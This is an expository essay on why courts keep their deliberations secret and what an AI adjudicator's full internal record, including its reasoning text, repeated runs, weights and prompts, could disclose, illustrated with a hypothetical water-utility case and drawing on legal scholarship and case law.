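# Secret judicial deliberation and full disclosure of an AI adjudicator's internal process

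## What courts publish and what an AI adjudicator could publish

Judicial deliberation is the discussion judges hold before they rule, along with their drafts and provisional votes. Most courts keep it secret, by statute or by custom, and publish only the reasons for their ruling. An AI adjudicator is an AI system that decides legal disputes or drafts decisions for a human to sign. Its deliberation is a computation that the system's operator can store, copy and give to anyone. Some writers propose publishing the full record of each case, meaning everything the system took in and computed.

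Courts often give no reasons for their decisions. *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function* (Oldfather 2008) cites a count for one US federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, which disposed of roughly 60% of its caseload between 1989 and 1996 by summary order, a single sentence affirming the decision below. *A Theory of Judicial Candor* (Fallon 2017) notes that the US Supreme Court almost never explains why it declines to hear a case. An AI adjudicator's deliberation survives only if the operator saves it, but the operator could then publish all of it. No court has ever had that option, because a judge cannot publish everything that went through her head on the way to a ruling, even if she wants to.

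### Justifying a ruling and reporting how it came about

Legal theorists distinguish between how a judge reaches a decision, including her hunches and motives (discovery), and how she defends it in public (justification). Silveira (2014), in *Discovery and Justification of Judicial Decisions*, credits the philosopher Richard Wasserstrom with bringing the distinction to prominence in law. Wasserstrom used it to reconcile two schools, because he thought the Formalists had been studying justification and the American Realists discovery.

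In his example, which Oldfather retells, a judge thinks of the answer to a case while gazing at a sunset. An opinion describing the sunset would accurately report how the judge reached the answer but would not justify it. Martin Golding, another legal philosopher, took his example from chemistry. Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him as he dozed before a fire and saw the flames twist like snakes, but whether benzene is a ring has to be tested by experiment. Golding thinks the judicial opinion serves the same purpose as the experiment. He grants that it would be unfortunate if a judge did not sincerely hold the reasons she gives, but says this would not affect whether the ruling is justified.

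A ruling can be well justified and still come about for other reasons, even when the judges act respectably. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court announced an intermediate standard for testing laws that treat men and women differently. Justice Brennan, who wrote the opinion, believed the strictest standard was the right one. He could not get five votes for it, so he accepted a weaker standard to win over Justices Stewart and Powell, and never described the result as a compromise. Fallon uses the case to suggest that a duty to disclose every such bargain might do sound decision-making more harm than good. He argues that judges must believe the arguments they put forward, avoid deliberately misleading anyone, and try to make their reasoning intelligible. He treats disclosing the rest, even the thinking that decided the outcome, as an ideal that good judges often fail to meet.

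Oldfather is more troubled by the gap. Legal materials often support either side, so an opinion that discusses only doctrine can hide a non-legal motive. A lower court may then follow the stated doctrine perfectly and still be reversed, because the higher court's opinion didn't state its real preferences. He also doubts that the two stages are as separate as Wasserstrom supposed. A judge who starts with "the defendant wins" and, while writing, adds "because the plaintiff was also careless" has made a further decision, and future litigants will care more about that reason than about who won.

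Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, applies this distinction to machines. He observes that nobody expects a judge to disclose her neuron firing patterns or how her mind wandered, yet technical explanation tools offer roughly that to people whom a bank has refused a loan. He argues that those people need a justification that sets out the facts and the applicable provisions and connects them with an argument. *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* also notes that a judge's explanation need not reveal the process behind it and may rationalise it, but concludes that human judging is therefore a black box too, and that with a machine one might at least know the algorithm or the data. Górski's argument is sound for a borrower who wants to know what to do next. It is weaker as a general case against disclosure, since one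 reason nobody asks for a judge's firing patterns is that nobody could supply them.

### The water case

In a hypothetical case, a town's charter says nobody may "cut off" a household's water without a hearing. A household falls behind on its bill, and the utility reduces the flow to a trickle without a hearing. The household complains to an AI adjudicator, whose operator runs the system 20 times on the same file. Fourteen runs end in a finding of breach and six in a finding of no breach, and the published ruling follows the majority. Each run leaves 30,000 words of reasoning text, the step-by-step writing that a model produces before its answer. The published ruling has 4,000 words.

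All these figures are assumed and do not come from a real system. They imply 600,000 words of reasoning text, 150 times the length of the ruling. At 250 words a minute, the ruling would take 16 minutes to read and the reasoning text would take 40 hours.

Fidelity review means checking whether a ruling follows the governing text, in this case the charter. A reviewer would ask what meaning the adjudicator gave to "cut off", whether the words can bear that meaning, whether it fits the rest of the charter, and whether the facts satisfy it. She can ask all of this with only the 4,000 words in front of her. But suppose another clause of the charter lets the utility "cut off or reduce" the supply during repairs. In all six contrary runs, the model relies on that clause to argue that the drafters evidently knew how to cover reductions when they wanted to, and the published ruling never mentions it.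 Or suppose that in most of the other 14 runs, the model decides for the household as soon as the file mentions a newborn, and turns to the dictionaries afterwards. The charter has no provision about newborns. On Golding's view, the ruling stands if the dictionary argument is good, but on Oldfather's, the next household to lose its water pressure has some reason to feel misled if it has no newborn.

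### The layers of a full record

The outermost layer consists of the parties' submissions and evidence, and the standing instructions that the operator gives the model for every case. Anyone who can read a court file can read these. The parties already have most of this material, but they would not have the instructions. An instruction such as "where a term is unclear, prefer the reading that keeps utilities solvent" would largely decide the water case before the household filed anything, even though no legislature had enacted that rule. This layer is easy to disclose, apart from the private details in the evidence.

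Many legal AI systems also search a database and paste what they find into the model's input. These documents are most useful to a lawyer, who can compare what the search returned with what it should have returned. The published ruling may accurately quote a version of the charter that the town has since amended. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) requires a legal answer to include the chain of official acts behind it (who enacted the norm, who amended or suspended it, and when). By that demanding standard, a system that returns the correct text but cannot name those acts has failed to ground its answer.

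The reasoning text is the layer that most resembles a judge's deliberation. It is in ordinary language, so any literate person with 40 hours available could read it. The operator may not have it, however, because companies that sell access to a model sometimes give customers only a summary. The text could show readings of "cut off" that the model tried and dropped, and the point at which it settled on an outcome. Silveira points out that looking for the right answer and looking for arguments to support an answer are different processes, even though both consist of posing questions and testing ideas. A reader would need to tell them apart, since 30,000 words of reasoning text will contain a good deal of each. Experiments measuring the faithfulness of such text, the degree to which it reflects what produced the decision, have had mixed results.

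An AI adjudicator could decide the same case many times and publish every result, which a court cannot do because a judge remembers her earlier decision. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented, condensed each to five paragraphs, and put each to three models 20 times with randomness set as low as possible. Claude 3.5 failed to give the same answer all 20 times on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. Those models are now old, and the cases were chosen to be hard. A more durable finding is that a legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers from the same model to the same question found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed in how they weighed the considerations. Both answers in such a pair would presumably pass Golding's test, which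 is whether the stated reasons are adequate to the conclusion, and a reviewer who saw only one could not tell that the model had also given the opposite answer.

A tally of 14 to 6 is therefore useful, and anyone can understand it. It would also expose an operator who ran the system 20 times and published only the outcome it preferred. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), the scenarios on which a model's verdicts varied from run to run were also the ones where changing the scenario tended to flip them, which suggests that a split marks a question with several plausible answers. A split does not show that the machine is worse than people. On the measure reported in earlier work by Choi, the typical person's answer was 21 to 23 percentage points from the average human answer, and the models' answers were 19.7 to 24.1 points from it. But according to *Generative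 Gap Filling* (2026), the legally important figure is how often the bottom-line verdict flips, which Choi's work left out.

The 14 to 6 split is not equivalent to the vote of a twenty-member court, because all the runs come from one model and share its blind spots. The sample is also small. A result of 14 out of 20 is compatible, by the usual 95% interval, with a long-run share of breach findings from about 48% to 85%.

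An AI adjudicator's text is produced by its weights and activations, which could also be published. The weights are numbers fixed by training, and they stay the same from case to case. The activations are numbers the model computes using those weights as it processes each file. Only specialists with suitable tools can interpret either, and then only in part. They might find an influence that the text never mentions, such as a response to the household's neighbourhood. Publishing the weights would let anyone run a copy of the adjudicator, so a utility could privately rehearse its pleadings until the copy ruled in its favour. Developers also have commercial reasons not to publish. As *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* points out, the formula behind COMPAS, a risk score that courts in more than 20 US jurisdictions use for bail and sentencing, is a trade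 secret.

The last layer, version and settings, fits on half a page. It identifies the exact model and the options in force, including the "temperature", which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. A layperson would learn little from it, but an engineer could use it to check whether the operator switched models between two similar cases, and to run the case again. The rerun may not give the same result. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had one model, with its version fixed and its temperature at zero, compare 50 pairs of chatbot answers ten times. The verdict never changed on 40 pairs, but on the other ten, any two runs disagreed about a third of the time. In the water case, which split 14 to 6, any two runs disagreed 44% of the time. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) deliberately compared two closely matched chatbots and found that 21.2% of outcomes changed on a rerun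 with nothing altered. Neither experiment concerned law. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the hardware may be responsible, since servers may differ slightly in their arithmetic or add up the same numbers in a different order.

Rerunning an AI adjudicator allows a kind of review that no stored document does. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that moving adjudication into one or a few AI systems would permit more rigorous testing and correction than human-staffed adjudication does. A reviewer could delete the newborn from the file, or double the trickle, and count the findings of breach again. She would need access to the working system to do this, and may have little use for the 600,000 words.

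### Who would read it

The parties want to know why they won or lost and whether to appeal, and raw technical material is a poor way to tell them. Górski reports that when researchers showed lawyers texts in which the fragments that most influenced a classifier were marked, the lawyers were unsure how to interpret them because they were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument. Human decisions can also be unclear. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* describes decisions in high-volume agencies as boilerplate that cites obscure criteria and explains little to the person affected. The household in the water case needs a readable ruling. The utility's lawyers, having lost, would want the six contrary runs and would quote them on appeal whether or not those runs were right.

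An expert reviewer, such as an appeal court's technical staff or an outside auditor, has the time and tools that the parties lack. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) argues that legal AI needs both descriptive explanations, which show how the system reached its result, and persuasive ones, which argue for that result. It adds that a judge may need a detailed explanation, while a layperson is better served by a simple one. Most of the layers make sense only for an expert reviewer, who can also examine them under a duty of confidence. A court could therefore give the reviewer the full record without publishing any of it.

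Members of the public will mostly read the ruling or a newspaper's account of it. They could learn more from disclosure about patterns across many cases than from disclosure about any single case. *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* calls this transparency of options, meaning that citizens should be able to see which alternatives were available and the trade-offs of each. Its example is a bail algorithm by Kleinberg and colleagues. In simulations on New York data, the algorithm could cut missed court dates and re-arrests by up to 24.7% without increasing the number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Voters can use figures like these without reading any reasoning text.

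Two empirical questions remain. The first is whether the full record improves fidelity review by letting a reviewer catch departures from the charter that they would miss with only the 4,000 published words. The second is whether publishing the record changes the rulings, by altering either what the adjudicator produces or how people build and instruct it.

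## Why courts keep deliberations secret: the legal sources

A rule of judicial secrecy can cover what the judges said to each other, how each judge voted, or both. Among courts that keep the discussion secret, some disclose the votes and others don't. A few courts deliberate in public. Lawyers defend secrecy mainly by arguing that it lets judges speak candidly, helps them persuade one another, shields them from outside pressure, and gives the ruling more authority. All four arguments concern human judges, and whether they apply to a machine is a separate question.

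### Discussions and votes

In the French tradition, a court issues its judgment as a single body. The judges deliberate in private, publish no dissents, and don't reveal how each of them voted. The EU's top court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, works this way, and its judges swear in open court to keep their deliberations secret. Azizi (2011), then a judge at the EU's General Court, notes in *Unveiling the EU Courts' Internal Decision-Making Process* that the rule hides even how many judges supported a judgment. A party that loses before a panel of five cannot tell whether the vote was 5 to 0 or 3 to 2. The secrecy continues after the case ends, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (2014) checks requests to see its historical archives against the same rule.

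The treaties never expressly banned dissents. Dunoff and Pollack (2026), in *Understanding the European Courts*, trace the practice of not publishing them to the European Coal and Steel Community, whose founders designed its court much like a French administrative court. The legal texts made deliberations secret and did not mention dissent, and the first judges took the omission as a prohibition. Dunoff and Pollack find this unpersuasive, because judges at the International Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg must also keep deliberations secret but still publish dissents. The Strasbourg judges write separate opinions in about two-thirds of cases. The statute of the Unified Patent Court (UPC) has an article on the secrecy of deliberations and, two articles later, one on dissenting opinions.

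Common-law courts generally keep the discussion secret and publish the votes. The nine justices of the US Supreme Court confer alone, and any who disagree with the result can publish a dissent. Miller and Sastri (1973), in *Secrecy and the Supreme Court*, point out that this arrangement is fairly recent. For centuries English judges conferred and decided aloud in open court. Lord Mansfield, who became chief justice of the King's Bench in 1756, introduced brief conferences followed by a unanimous opinion, but his successor dropped the practice. The first US justices each delivered their own opinions until Chief Justice John Marshall moved the discussion into a private conference and usually announced a single opinion for the Court. Thomas Jefferson objected that nobody could now find out which judges had agreed or why, so Congress could never gather the evidence to impeach one.

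Miller and Sastri think that this was the point, and connect Marshall's practice with the impeachment of Justice Samuel Chase in 1804. The dates fit poorly, because Marshall joined the Court in 1801 and adopted the practice almost immediately. The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn, whom they quote, had a more practical explanation, which was that judges had begun to postpone their decisions until after the argument, and advance news of a ruling could be worth money.

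Germany's Federal Constitutional Court used to keep its votes secret. Legislation of December 1970 let its judges publish them, though they do so sparingly. Miller and Sastri, who relied on a study from 1969, still describe the court as having no dissents.

Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court deliberates in public in some cases. In the procedure that Miller and Sastri describe, one judge circulates a written report to the others. On the day of decision, the judges sit in a courtroom with reporters and the public present. The reporting judge reads the report, any judge who disagrees responds, the rest join in, and they vote by show of hands. Spectators can therefore see dissenting votes that the written judgment does not record. Under the statute now in force, the judges deliberate aloud only if they are not unanimous, if the presiding judge orders it, or if one of them asks for it. They decide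 all other cases by circulating the file. The public therefore sees mostly disagreements, and only after the judges have exchanged views on paper.

Mexico's Supreme Court also debated in public when Miller and Sastri wrote, and Brazil's now televises its sessions. *Comment on Secrecy and the Supreme Court* (Howard, 1973), a political scientist's reply to Miller and Sastri, mentions rumours that Swiss judges met privately before big cases. Howard offers no evidence for the rumours, but opening a court's meeting to the public does carry the risk that the judges will hold a private one beforehand.

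A much older rule appears in the Mishnah, a compilation of Jewish law from around 200 CE. Under Sanhedrin 3:7, a judge who leaves the court must not tell the losing party that he sided with them but his colleagues outvoted him. The passage cites two biblical verses against talebearing. Nevins (2008), in *Sanhendrin 3:7*, takes it to mean that the court's deliberations were secret, but asks whether the secrecy covered everything the judges said or only the vote. The text itself forbids only revealing the vote, and is aimed at a judge who tries to keep a litigant's goodwill by blaming his colleagues.

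### Juries, officials and internal documents

US law also protects jury deliberations. According to *Sacrificing Secrecy* (Harawa, 2021), juries have deliberated in secret since medieval times, on the theory that privacy keeps jurors impartial. After the verdict, a "no-impeachment" rule generally bars jurors from testifying about what happened in the jury room. The rule has exceptions for outside interference, such as a bribe, but is otherwise strict. In *Tanner v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court applied it to reports that jurors had spent the trial drinking, taking drugs and falling asleep.

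In *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017), the Court created an exception for racial bias. After a trial for sexual offences, two jurors told the defence lawyer that a third had argued the defendant was guilty because he was Mexican. The Court held that when a juror makes a clear statement that he relied on racial stereotypes or animus to convict, the constitutional right to an impartial jury requires the trial court to consider the evidence. Harawa objects that this exception means little if defendants cannot find out what the jurors said. The defence in *Peña-Rodriguez* knew only because two jurors chose to talk. Harawa would have courts record jury deliberations in criminal cases and include the recordings in the trial record.

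Officials who decide cases have a similar protection. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), livestock firms at the Kansas City stockyards challenged the maximum rates that the Secretary of Agriculture had set. The trial court let their lawyers question him about how much of the record he had studied and what he had discussed with his staff. The Supreme Court said the questioning should never have been allowed. Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that judges may not be questioned this way and that officials doing similar work deserve the same respect. The protection depends on the official having explained the decision. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Transportation Secretary had approved a highway through a Memphis park without formal findings, and the Court said the trial judge could call the officials to testify if there was no other way to review the decision.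 Where formal findings exist, a challenger first needs strong evidence of bad faith or improper behaviour.

Anyone may request records from a US federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act, but the privilege for deliberative documents lets the agency withhold drafts, advice and recommendations that came before a decision. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975), the Supreme Court reasoned that staff who expect the public to read their advice will write it less frankly, and that decisions will suffer. The Court refused to protect memos that explain a decision already made, since releasing them cannot harm the advice that led to it. An agency must also release an internal memo that it adopts as its official reasons. Since 2016, the privilege has not covered documents that are at least 25 years old. The Act does not apply to courts, which have mostly kept their drafts private by custom.

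### Candor among judges

Frankfurter also defended the secrecy of his own Court, saying it could not function effectively under the publicity that Congress and the executive face. Miller and Sastri complain that the justices usually assert the need for secrecy without arguing for it. Justice Brennan, for instance, wrote that the conference was secret for "obvious reasons" and did not name them.

Howard argues that appeal judges have to try out positions they may later drop, and that a position is harder to drop once a judge has defended it in front of reporters. He found in the justices' private papers that Justice Black had changed his mind in *Martin v. Struthers* (1943), a case about door-to-door leafleting, and that this changed the result. Earl Warren, chief justice when the Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), said that the justices had agreed unanimously to end school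 segregation because they talked for weeks before anyone voted.

Howard adds that judges test a principle by applying it to cases that nobody has brought. In the private discussion of *Everson v. Board of Education* (1947), a case about public money for bus fares to church schools, Justice Rutledge proposed forbidding state aid to any private school. If he had said so in public, private schools across the country would have started to worry about cases that nobody had brought.

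Miller and Sastri reply that the justices have life tenure and can speak frankly without risking their jobs. They point out that Justices Black, Douglas and Murphy publicly changed their minds in 1942 about compulsory flag salutes in schools. The example only partly answers Howard, because the three announced a settled view two years after the original case, and he is worried about judges who are still making up their minds. Howard's evidence is also incomplete. All of the Court's discussions were secret, so he cannot know whether the justices who changed their minds in them would have done the same in public. He admits that nobody has systematic proof either way.

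The need for candor is also a weaker reason for secrecy once the court has ruled. Before then, a leak could let investors trade on the outcome or set off a political campaign to change it. Justice Clark warned that premature disclosure would destroy the whole process of decision, but Miller and Sastri answer that this cannot justify silence after the ruling. Howard agrees that the case for secrecy is weaker by then, and would open dead justices' papers to the public after a delay. The length of the delay presumably matters, since judges who expect their remarks in next week's newspaper will probably be nearly as careful as they would be on live television, but would have less to fear if historians found the remarks 25 years later.

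### Collegiality

Collegiality, as distinct from candor in what a judge says, is about whether her colleagues can change her mind. The best-known account of it is by Harry Edwards, a judge on the federal appeals court in Washington. *The Effects of Collegiality on Judicial Decision Making* (Edwards, 2003) argues that judges share an interest in getting the law right and are therefore "willing to listen, persuade, and be persuaded". They do not have to be friends or think alike, but they must be able to disagree without taking offence. Edwards thinks that judges who work together in this way are less likely to divide along party lines. Secrecy plausibly helps, because a judge can concede a point to a colleague without the losing side, or the politicians who appointed her, watching. The argument does not require secret votes, though, since Edwards's own court publishes its dissents.

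Sen (2013), in *Courting Deliberation*, doubts that judges deliberate through reasoned argument. Philosophers such as John Rawls and Ronald Dworkin treated courts as models of it, but Sen thinks they inferred too much from the written opinions. Presidents choose Supreme Court justices largely for their fixed views, and five votes out of nine decide a case, so the other justices have to win over the one in the middle. Sen concludes that their private discussions are closer to bargaining in Congress than to a seminar.

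Her main evidence is a study by Lee Epstein and Jack Knight. They studied the Court's leading cases from the 1970s and 1980s and found that in over two-thirds of them, one or more justices tried to bargain with the opinion's author, often by private memo. In one memo, Justice Rehnquist told three colleagues that he had agreed to make changes to his opinion in return for Justice Stevens's vote, the fifth he needed.

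It is hard to tell from such memos whether the justices were bargaining or reasoning. A justice who writes "I will join if you remove part three" may be trading a vote, or may think part three is wrong. The memos also come from the drafting stage, and may not record arguments that changed someone's mind in conversation. And the cases were the most contested ones at an unusual court. *Collegial Decision-Making in the US Courts of Appeals* (Edwards, 2020) finds very few dissenting or concurring opinions in the ordinary US appeals courts. This could be because judges persuade each other, because most appeals are easy, or because busy judges do not think a dissent is worth writing.

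Howard can accept most of what Sen says. He takes private bargaining among the justices for granted, because he thinks that lower courts need one clear opinion and that nine people cannot write one without bargaining. His case for secrecy differs from Edwards's and is less appealing. The public gets a usable rule but never learns what each justice gave up for it. Miller and Sastri, who describe many opinions as the end-products of bargaining, think the public ought to know about those concessions.

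### Independence from outside pressure

Azizi's argument begins with how EU judges are appointed and reappointed. They serve six-year terms, and each judge's home government decides whether to propose her for another. Some initial terms are much shorter, such as the roughly seven months given to Sweden's first judge at what is now the General Court. If votes were public, a government could drop a judge who had ruled against it, and she would know this when she voted. Secrecy keeps the government from learning how she voted, so it cannot punish her for it. Azizi says that any judge who will need another job after leaving the bench would face the same pressure if votes were public.

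This has happened at the European Court of Human Rights, where votes are public. Dunoff and Pollack report that by the late 1990s some states had stopped renominating judges who had delivered adverse judgments or separate opinions. The member states eventually replaced renewable six-year terms with a single nine-year term, and the judges went on dissenting. So a court can protect its judges without hiding their votes if their terms can't be renewed. Koen Lenaerts, the president of the EU court, doubts that this is an improvement. He says that a judge at the human rights court spends the last three years of the term negotiating with the government about what to do next, whereas 90% of EU member states automatically renew a judge who is doing the work.

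Miller and Sastri call the argument that secrecy protects judges' independence "shallow" when applied to US Supreme Court justices, who serve for life. They add that open deliberation would show the public that nobody was pressuring the justices. In Marshall's time, secrecy led to rumours that the other justices decided cases as he wished even when he had stepped aside. Howard answers that federal trial judges in the South also had life tenure, yet some gave way to local hostility when they had to enforce desegregation and voting rights. This does show that tenure is not always enough, but those judges mostly sat alone, so everyone knew who had made each ruling and a secrecy rule would not have helped them. The Supreme Court also publishes its justices' votes, so secrecy protects a justice while the case is pending, but afterwards it protects only what she said in deliberations and any preliminary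 votes she cast.

The independence argument is also a better reason for hiding judges' names than for hiding their arguments. Nevins asks whether the public has a right to know which arguments a court used even if each judge's vote stays secret. On a large court, an anonymous summary of the discussion would do little to help a vengeful government identify individual judges, but on a small one, regular readers might recognise a judge by what she said.

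### The authority of a single ruling

EU judges also believe that a court has more authority when it gives a single answer, and that national courts in many different legal systems find such an answer easier to apply. Howard makes a similar argument about *Brown*. He writes that if the justices' positions had hardened when Warren took over as chief justice, the Court would apparently have ordered the end of school segregation by 6 votes to 3. Southern officials who wanted to resist would then have had three dissents to quote.

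The judges in Strasbourg, by contrast, believe that a published dissent shows the losing party that at least one judge took its arguments seriously, and forces the majority to answer them. Dunoff and Pollack point out that if the judges of both courts think their own practice adds to legitimacy, legitimacy cannot explain why they chose differently. A single opinion can also be vague, and David Edward, a former judge at the EU court, compared some of its judgments to a camel, the proverbial horse designed by a committee.

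Miller and Sastri suspect that the US justices want to be seen as finding the law, and fear for their standing if the public learns how much they negotiate. Howard also rejects this version of the argument, calling it "a Platonic lie". Opinion polls give it little support. In a 1972 Gallup poll that Miller and Sastri cite, the judiciary came last of the three branches for public trust, scoring 60 to the legislature's 62 and the executive's 67. Sen cites 2010 figures that put approval of the Supreme Court between 50% and 60%, and support for Congress generally between 20% and 25%. The questions differed, but the Court's conference was equally secret in both periods, so secrecy can hardly explain the Court's move from last place to well ahead of Congress. Sen adds that approval is worth little if it comes from ignorance of the Court. In a 2006 poll, 77% of Americans could name two of Snow White's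 seven dwarfs, while 24% could name two justices.

Courts may also keep deliberations secret to protect judges' reputations. Llewellyn suspected that courts stayed silent about past deliberations partly to unite against critics. Justice William Johnson of the Marshall Court wrote to Jefferson that he had been surprised to find Marshall delivering all the opinions, and had soon discovered that this was because one colleague was incompetent, another "could not be got to think or write", and a third was slow and glad to avoid the trouble. The public would have noticed these failings under the old practice, in which every judge gave an opinion aloud. More than a century later, Justice Black left instructions to burn his notes of the justices' discussions. Miller and Sastri object that he made those notes while doing a public job, and Howard agrees that sparing judges embarrassment is no reason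 to keep their papers closed.

But publicity gives judges a different way to protect their reputations. The judge in the Mishnah wants to talk because he hopes the loser will think well of him. A judge who deliberates on camera can seek approval at every meeting, and will sometimes be tempted to speak to the audience when she should be answering her colleagues.

### When published reasons are enough for review

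These rules assume that a reviewer can usually do her work without knowing what the judges said to each other. This is mostly right on questions of law, because an appeal court can check a trial judge's stated reading of a statute against the text. In the United States, an appeal court can even uphold a judgment on a ground the trial judge never mentioned. Courts are stricter with agencies. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), they have judged an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency itself gave, but they still do not ask to see the discussion behind those grounds.

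Stated reasons are not enough when the complaint is about motive. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Commerce Secretary said he was adding a citizenship question to the census to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Supreme Court held that the law allowed the question and that he had enough evidence to justify asking it. But it sent the decision back because it concluded from internal emails and officials' testimony that the stated reason was contrived. Nobody could have discovered this from the published explanation, which was adequate on its face. Judges' motives can also be challenged. In *Bracy v. Gramley* (1997), a man had been sentenced to death by a Chicago judge who took bribes to acquit other defendants. The man claimed that the judge was especially harsh on those who had not paid, in order to hide the bribery, and the Supreme Court let his lawyers look for evidence.

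Published reasons can also leave out material that the judges used. Miller and Sastri describe justices who did their own research, and report that the Solicitor General once arranged for a leading legal historian to spend a year writing a history of treason for the Court. A party cannot rebut a source if it does not know the judge has read it. This is a good reason to tell the parties what the judges read, which a court could do without revealing anything the judges said in deliberation.

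The hardest omission to detect is a good argument on the other side. Miller and Sastri observe that in most litigation a court could start from either of two respectable premises, and that majorities rarely explain why they chose theirs. Justice Harlan made this complaint in his dissent in *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961), on illegally seized evidence, and readers know about it because the Court publishes dissents. Suppose three human judges had decided the water case by 2 to 1, and the dissenting judge had relied on the clause that lets the utility "cut off or reduce" the supply during repairs. A common-law court would publish her dissent, and a reviewer would find the clause there. At the EU court, the clause would appear only if the majority mentioned it. A careful reviewer might still find it by reading the whole charter, but would not know that it had persuaded one of the judges.

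## Proposals and rules on what an AI adjudicator must disclose

Proposals to make AI adjudicators disclose more than their published reasons differ on how much should be disclosed and to whom. The broadest would give nearly everything to the parties and the appeal court, but not to the public. Binding rules require far less, and an arbitration service that already uses AI to draft awards does not show the parties the drafts.

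### A discoverable record

*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) proposes that an AI system log all its inputs and outputs, including the prompt, the documents it retrieved, its intermediate reasoning steps and the results of any checks it ran on its own answer. The paper calls this log a "discoverable record", which means the opposing parties could demand to see it. An appeal court could use it to trace how the system reached its conclusion. A judge whose ruling drew on an AI draft would have to tell the parties, and perhaps give them the system's report.

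Their main reason is that a small change in a prompt can produce a very different answer. Lawyers in an adversarial trial would want to challenge a prompt with that much influence, so they need to know what it said. Linna and Linna compare the choice of a model to an expert witness's choice of scientific instrument, which the other side may question. In the water case, the household's lawyer could use the log to challenge an instruction that favoured the utility.

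They also compare reading the log to examining a human judge's reasoning for errors. This comparison is weaker, because an appeal court examines the judge's published reasons and does not see her drafts. An expert witness is a closer match, but since 2010 US federal courts have generally protected experts' draft reports, while letting the other side see the facts and data the expert considered. By that standard, the parties in the water case would get the prompt and the retrieved documents but not the 600,000 words of reasoning text. A supporter of the proposal could reply that the rule exists because experts had been avoiding written drafts they might have to hand over. A model told to reason in writing will do so regardless of who reads the result, although its operator might tell it not to reason in writing.

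The proposal covers only part of the full record. It leaves out the weights and activations, and it would not require an operator to run a case 20 times. Linna and Linna's design requirement for transparency also sets a minimum much shorter than the log. The system would have to show the key legal sources it relied on, the main steps of its reasoning, and any estimate of its own confidence that influenced the outcome. A published ruling could include all of that in a page or two.

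They also sketch a system for small consumer claims whose record would be easier to trust. A language model reads the documents and extracts the dates, amounts and other facts, with a citation for each. A conventional program then applies rules that lawyers wrote in advance, and prints the rules and facts it used. That list is an accurate account of the legal step because the program did nothing else. The list doesn't protect against the language model misreading a date, but a reviewer could check the citation. The design suits time limits and damages caps. It would not have settled the water case unless somebody had already written a rule on whether a trickle counts as "cutting off".

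### More for experts than for the public

Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues argue for "reviewability", which would require the operator to keep a comprehensive record of how it commissioned, designed and used a system, including who was responsible for what. They think most people care much more about the purpose and outcomes of an automated process than about the model's inner workings. A court that accepted this could give different groups different levels of access to the record. The public would get the ruling and a general description of the system, the parties would also get the prompt and the retrieved documents, and technical staff at the appeal court would get everything.

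Grading access would protect confidential material, but the losing party would have to rely on someone else to examine it thoroughly. The utility's lawyers would have a motive to search the contrary runs, whereas a court technician who found nothing wrong with the software might stop there. In patent and trade-secret cases, courts already partly solve this problem by letting each side's lawyers or experts inspect confidential documents on condition that they don't show them to their own clients. The household in the water case could hardly afford this, since an expert would probably charge more for a morning's work than the household owes on its bill.

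### A stricter duty to state reasons

Other proposals would leave access to the record unchanged and require the human judge to explain more. *The Judicial Duty to State Reasons in the Age of Automation* (Hendrickx, 2024) considers strengthening the duty to give reasons when judges use generative AI to draft. Under the low European minimum, a court must answer the parties' arguments that could decide the case, but not every argument, and the duty does not depend on whether the reasoning is correct. The ruling would therefore have to address the clause about repairs if the utility had relied on it, but could omit the clause if it appeared only in the model's reasoning.

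In later work, Hendrickx writes that a judge would also have to name the system and its version, give her prompts, mark the passages the system wrote, and explain at what stage she used it and how she checked its output. The judge would state whether the system had changed her initial view of the case, describe how it works in general and, where necessary, explain why it produced this particular output. UNESCO's guidelines for courts already contain some of these items, such as quotation marks around text that AI wrote.

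Hendrickx stresses that she is not asking judges to reveal their true motives. But judges who report that the system changed their minds are describing how they reached their decisions, which courts otherwise let them keep private. Their reports may also be wrong, because once they have read a draft they can't be sure what they would have thought without it.

At least one judge has voluntarily disclosed more than these proposals would require. In a 2024 appeal about an armed robbery, the sentence depended partly on whether the robber had "physically restrained" a victim. Judge Kevin Newsom asked three chatbots, ten times each, what the phrase ordinarily means, and published the answers with his separate opinion so that readers could see how much they varied. But he used the answers as evidence of ordinary usage and had reached his own view of the phrase, so his disclosure shows little about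 how a judge would report on a system that had drafted the ruling.

Hendrickx raises most of the objections herself. Judges have no technical training, and methods for explaining a model's output are only approximate. Long technical passages can obscure the reasons that matter. In Brazil and Mexico, where the duty to give reasons is stricter, litigants often appeal simply because they disagree with the reasoning. The extra work would also take back some of the time the system was meant to save. She leaves open whether the stronger duty would be worthwhile. Most of these objections are to the technical explanations, though, since naming the model and attaching the prompt takes a few minutes and needs no training.

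### Fishbowl and reasoned transparency

Writing in 2019 about US government agencies that use machine learning, Cary Coglianese and David Lehr distinguish two kinds of transparency. "Fishbowl" transparency lets the public see what officials are doing, for example through open meetings and access to documents. "Reasoned" transparency requires officials to explain why they acted, for example in a published statement of grounds. Coglianese and Lehr argue that neither requires anything close to total disclosure. Laws on access to documents have exceptions, including one for deliberative documents. They think an agency can meet its legal duty to give reasons by explaining an algorithm's purpose, its design and the basics of how it works.

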